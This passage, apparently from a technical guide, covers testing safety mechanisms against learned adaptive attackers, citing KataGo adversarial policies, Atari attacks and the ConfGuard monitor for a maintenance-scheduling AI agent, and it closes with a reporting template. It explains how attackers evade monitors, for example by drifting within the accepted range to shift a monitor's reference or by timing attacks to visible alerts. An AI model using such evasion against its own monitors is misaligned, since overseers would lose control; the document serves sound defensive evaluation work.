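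Shuffling results are also easy to misread. The best schedule in the sweep alternates 15 harmful steps with 20 harmless ones. If the tester shuffles the steps individually, a run of 20 harmless steps comes only about once in 170,000 steps, and the harm almost vanishes. The original schedule used no observations, so this drop isn't evidence that the attacker was reacting to the mechanism. If the tester instead shuffles whole bursts and whole rests, the schedule stays the same. The harm therefore depends on the lengths of the bursts and rests, which points the engineer to the 20-step rule.

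### When to attack and what to do

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separated the two choices in attacks on programs that play Atari video games. Their attacker slightly altered the images that the program saw, so that it would take the action it had rated worst. The attacker did this only when the program strongly preferred one action, which the researchers measured as

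c = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action)

The attacker altered the image whenever c reached a chosen threshold. In Pong, c is high when the ball is close to the program's paddle. It is low when the ball is far away, because the program's next move hardly matters then.

Across five games, Lin and colleagues' attack altered about 25% of the images on average and lowered the scores as much as other researchers' attacks, which had altered every image. Whether this makes the weakness timing-dependent depends on how many images the attacker may alter. An attacker who may alter every image can do as much damage without timing the attack, but good timing could matter a lot if the attacker may alter only a quarter of them.

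The experiment doesn't establish how much choosing the moments contributed, because it didn't include an attack on a random quarter of the images. If random timing lowered the scores just as far, choosing the moments added nothing, and the older attack altered more images than it needed to. To learn how much the choice of alteration contributed, a tester could keep the chosen moments and replace the calculated alterations with random noise of the same size.

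### Rewriting the attack in a few rules

On the gateway, a rewrite can show which signal matters. A state machine that detects an alert only when the gateway blocks one of its acts does about a third as much harm as one that detects every alert. If only the second machine matches the learned attack, most of the gap comes from detecting the alerts. An engineer could then hide the alerts, for example by making the gateway respond equally slowly at all times.

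People can also carry out a learned attack themselves, as they have in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. People have attacked and repaired KataGo repeatedly, and the win rate clearly measures harm, although KataGo isn't a safety mechanism. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

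The trained attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, but it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of this weakness. The attack was hard to find, and training it took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). A later attacker only needs to read about the attack and practise it.

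The human player still responded to the board, as any sensible Go player must, so replaying a fixed list of moves would fail whether or not KataGo had this weakness. S would be close to zero even though the weakness is in how KataGo evaluates rings rather than in when the attacker acts. The distinction between structural and timing-dependent weaknesses is useful only for mechanisms that a blind attack could plausibly harm.

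### Trying the attack elsewhere

Wang and colleagues ran the ring attack, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against programs this strong. People using the same strategy later beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai. They could adjust to a different opponent, whereas the attacker was trained on KataGo's replies.

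In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the design of KataGo's neural network made it vulnerable. They built a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, even though more visits normally make KataGo-style programs harder to beat.

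In a transfer test, the tester should therefore first run the attack unchanged, then train it against the new mechanism with a stated budget. Stopping after the first step would have made the vision transformer look almost immune.

### Repairing the fault and training again

Wang and colleagues' first attack on KataGo, which was simpler than the ring attack, got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't change the outcome. After that, the old attack lost all 1,000 games, and several hand-written attacks also did badly. A tester with only fixed attacks would have had good reason to think the repair had worked. But Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired program, which produced the ring attack.

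Later repairs trained KataGo on positions containing such rings. The table compares the earlier attack with new ones trained against each repaired version.

| Repaired version | Earlier attack's wins | New attacks' wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 1,048 of 1,048 games, with no search by KataGo |
| Network of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
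| Network of December 2023, with more such training | 0% | 91% at 512 visits (a different trick); 65% at 4,096 visits (a ring attack) |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and repair | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 visits |

The number of visits strongly affects how often an attack wins. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27% at 65,536 visits. After KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

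The last row of the table could mislead a tester. At 4,096 visits the new attacker won just 4% of games, and further training had stopped helping, but the low win rate mainly reflected that attacker's weakness. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% against the same version of KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. It had used 26% as much computing power as went into training that version, while the weaker attacker had used less than 5%.

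The same thing happened in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine. The attackers did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained against, so those repairs appeared to work. But the final attacker beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training, and that the three versions were no more robust than the last.

Each repair stopped the attack it was designed for, and some increased the compute needed to find the next one. The early-passing attack had taken about 20 GPU-days of training, so the ring attack took roughly 110 times as much. A report on a repair should give that figure as well as the new harm rate, since a real attacker might not have enough compute. If attackers can copy a published method, the added compute requirement protects the mechanism only until someone publishes the attack.

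A repair can also move the weakness elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. After the network was trained further on attacked examples, successful attacks at its weakest point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then succeeded mostly at a different point, so total harm could have fallen by much less than 96%.

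Old weaknesses may also return. In two experiments, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) alternated attacks and repairs on robot software for eight generations. Some failures recurred, and the paper recommends testing each new version against earlier opponents. This problem hardly arose in Go, because each repaired version kept training on games from all the previous rounds.

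### An attacker that drifts through the permitted range

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a monitor for an AI agent that schedules maintenance on simulated jet engines. A program uses sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles each engine has left. The attacker alters the readings slightly, so that a healthy engine seems close to failure and the agent orders unnecessary work.

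An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The monitor relies on this to check new predictions. It takes up to 30 earlier predictions that it accepted, adjusts them for the time that has passed, and uses their median as a reference. If a new prediction is too far from the reference, a person makes the decision instead.

The table gives the share of healthy cases in which each attack caused a false alarm. The fixed attack adds the same alteration to every reading. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's threshold and tries to stay below it.

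| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Training the predictor on attacked readings | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector of unusual readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| The monitor | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector was perfect against the fixed attack, but the monitor was far better against the adaptive one. This adaptive attacker, however, attacks only once, after a history of honest readings. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested an attacker that keeps attacking, planning each change afresh and staying within the range the monitor accepts. It succeeded 63.8% of the time. Each accepted prediction becomes part of the monitor's history, so the attacker gradually lowers the reference.

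Shortening the monitor's history from 30 predictions to five made it slightly better against the single strike and much worse against the persistent attacker. The attackers' success rates were 3.3% and 86.8%, respectively. An engineer who tuned the monitor against single strikes would have chosen the wrong setting.

When the fixed attack continued throughout an engine's decline, it caused false alarms in 14.2% of healthy cases. Treating these shares as harm rates gives an S of 0.142/0.638, or about 0.22, which suggests a timing-dependent weakness. But the fixed alteration makes the prediction drop suddenly. A hand-written alteration that grew a little with each reading might also drift through the permitted range, without observing anything. The study doesn't test such an attack. Replaying the persistent attacker's alterations on different engines would be another easy check. The 63.8% is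 also an upper bound, because the simulated attacker could set predictions more freely than a real one. For both reasons, the true S could be higher than 0.22.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose anchoring the monitor to a reference that the attacker can't change, such as the last inspection by a person. They tested part of this repair by updating the reference only at intervals. Updating every 25 cycles lowered the persistent attacker's success rate from 63.8% to 48.0%. Updating every 50 cycles gave a rate of 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine's condition and the permitted range had widened. The repair helps only with frequent inspections, and even then the attacker succeeds in nearly half of the healthy cases.

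### Matching the two attackers

A fair comparison gives both kinds of attacker the same knowledge. In the tests of the monitor, the adaptive attackers knew the thresholds and the fixed attacker didn't, so the gap between their results combines the effect of knowing the thresholds with the effect of planning. A hand-written attack based on the same thresholds would separate the two effects.

The attack budgets must match as well. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to formulate an attack on a neural network. One looks for the smallest change that alters the output, and the other looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. A tester can likewise fix the harm and compare the effort, as Lin and colleagues did, but S requires fixing the effort and comparing the harm. Getting the same damage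 from a quarter of the effort doesn't mean that the full effort would do four times the damage, because a game score can fall only so far.

Both attackers should also be measured with the same harm statistic over the same kind of episode. Comparing one attack's average with another's 95th percentile, as part of the jamming study does, can show a gap between two identical attacks. The statistic must also cover the harm that matters. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, sensor attacks had a 0% success rate against an undefended agent. The agent had given the same answer to all 300 harmless queries, and the scoring never counted that answer as harmful. The attack therefore had nothing to change, and the 0% wasn't evidence that the agent was robust. Another attacker forced the monitor to refer 96.1% of decisions to people, which counted as no harm on the main measure but nearly stopped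 the agent from working.

A report should include how well the system works when nobody attacks it and how well it works under fixed attacks, even when a learned attack is stronger. Liu and colleagues point out that defences built for the worst case can perform poorly under weak attacks or none, which may be much more common in practice.

The search budgets don't have to be equal, since the aim is to find the strongest attack of each kind, but the report must state both. If a person worked on the fixed attack for an afternoon and the learned one took 2,000 GPU-days on a cluster, a gap between their results may only show that one search was more thorough. A useful control would be to give the blind schedules as many simulator runs as the learned attacker had.

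### Picking the best of many attacks

Picking the strongest of many attacks inflates its measured success rate, just as picking the best schedule in a sweep inflates its measured harm rate. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one 100 times. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the measured rates are approximately normally distributed, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or 10 + 1.87 × 3 = 15.6%. The exact binomial calculation gives 15.9%.

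The error affects S if the two attacks were chosen from different numbers of candidates. Suppose the learned attack is the best of 20 saved copies and the fixed attack is a single schedule. If the two are equally strong, the learned attack will appear to succeed in about 15.9% of trials and the fixed attack in about 10%, so the measured S would be 0.63 instead of 1.

As with a sweep, the remedy is to report only fresh trials of the winner. Wang and colleagues tested each saved copy of their attacker in 50 games, then reported the strongest copy's results from more than 1,000 games. With so many games, luck in the original 50 could hardly affect the final figure.

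The tester also needs enough fresh trials to detect the difference that matters. About 700 independent trials of each attack give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 trials of each, the tester would usually miss it.

### What zero successes leave open

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate when no trial succeeds, which is about 3/n for large n. After 300 trials with no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no successes.

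The limit applies only to the attack that the tester ran. The old attack lost all 1,000 games against the version of KataGo with repaired passing, a result compatible with a win rate of at most 0.3%. The newly trained attack won every game against the same version.

The trials must also be independent. Arunkumar and colleagues scored 10,196 sets of sensor readings, but these came from only 100 engines, and consecutive sets from an engine shared 29 of their 30 cycles. If an attack failed on every set, the tester could rule out success on more than about 3% of engines. Treating the sets as independent would wrongly lower that limit to about 0.03%. Likewise, a tester who runs a single trained attacker 10,000 times learns little about what a second training run would produce.

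No finite set of tests can rule out attacks that nobody tried or failures under conditions that the tests didn't cover. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that tests also can't rule out behavior that changes after certification.

### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the invented gateway. The training details are also invented.

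| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanism and settings | Gateway, version 1; trust after 20 harmless steps; alerts last five steps |
| Harm counted | Successful harmful acts per step, over runs of 100,000 steps |
| Harm not counted | Delays for honest agents |
| Performance without an attack | The gateway allows every harmless request |
| Knowledge | Both attackers' designers know all the rules |
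| Observations | Fixed attack: a clock. Learned attack: its past actions, their results and whether an alert is on |
| Attack budget | One act per step, with no limit on blocked acts |
| Search for the fixed attack | 160 schedules, 20 runs each |
| Search for the learned attack | Ten seeds, five million steps each |
| Checks on training | The learned attack matches every schedule, finds both planted faults and has stopped improving |
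| Harm on fresh runs | Best schedule 0.151; strongest learned attack 0.667; the range over ten seeds is 0.61 to 0.667 |
| Measured S | 0.23 |
| Follow-up tests | Replay: 0. Learner with only a clock: 0.15. Three-mode state machine: 0.667 |
| Diagnosis | Timing-dependent, for attackers that can see alerts |
| Repair and new test | Hide the alerts, then rerun all attacks and train new ones |

To measure the value of observation, a tester may let the learned attack observe more than the fixed one. The tester should then disclose this difference, as this report does, and attribute the gap in results to observation only after the follow-up tests. The tester should also disclose whether the threshold for calling a weakness structural was chosen after seeing the results.

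The diagnosis itself needs only two or three sentences. For a structural weakness, the cumulative-sum monitor without noise provides an example:

> The weakness is structural. Over 1,000 steps, a constant attack that observed nothing did 500 units of harm without raising an alarm, and we can prove that no attack could do more than 505. Lowering the allowance per step would help, but hiding the monitor's running total would not.

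For a timing-dependent weakness, the report should name the signal that the attacker uses and the attackers to whom the diagnosis applies:

> For attackers that can see alerts, the weakness depends on timing. On fresh runs, the best of 160 blind schedules did 0.151 units of harm per step, while an attacker that saw the alerts did 0.667. A three-mode state machine that used the same signal did as well as that attacker, so we will hide the alerts and train new attackers.

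An undecided result should include the reason and the next experiment:

> We could not determine whether the weakness depends on timing. The best blind schedule did 0.10 units of harm per step. The strongest of five learned attacks did 0.12, but the other four did less than 0.05 and none found the planted fault. The mechanism allows at least 0.12 units of harm per step. We will train attackers with a longer memory before we choose a repair.
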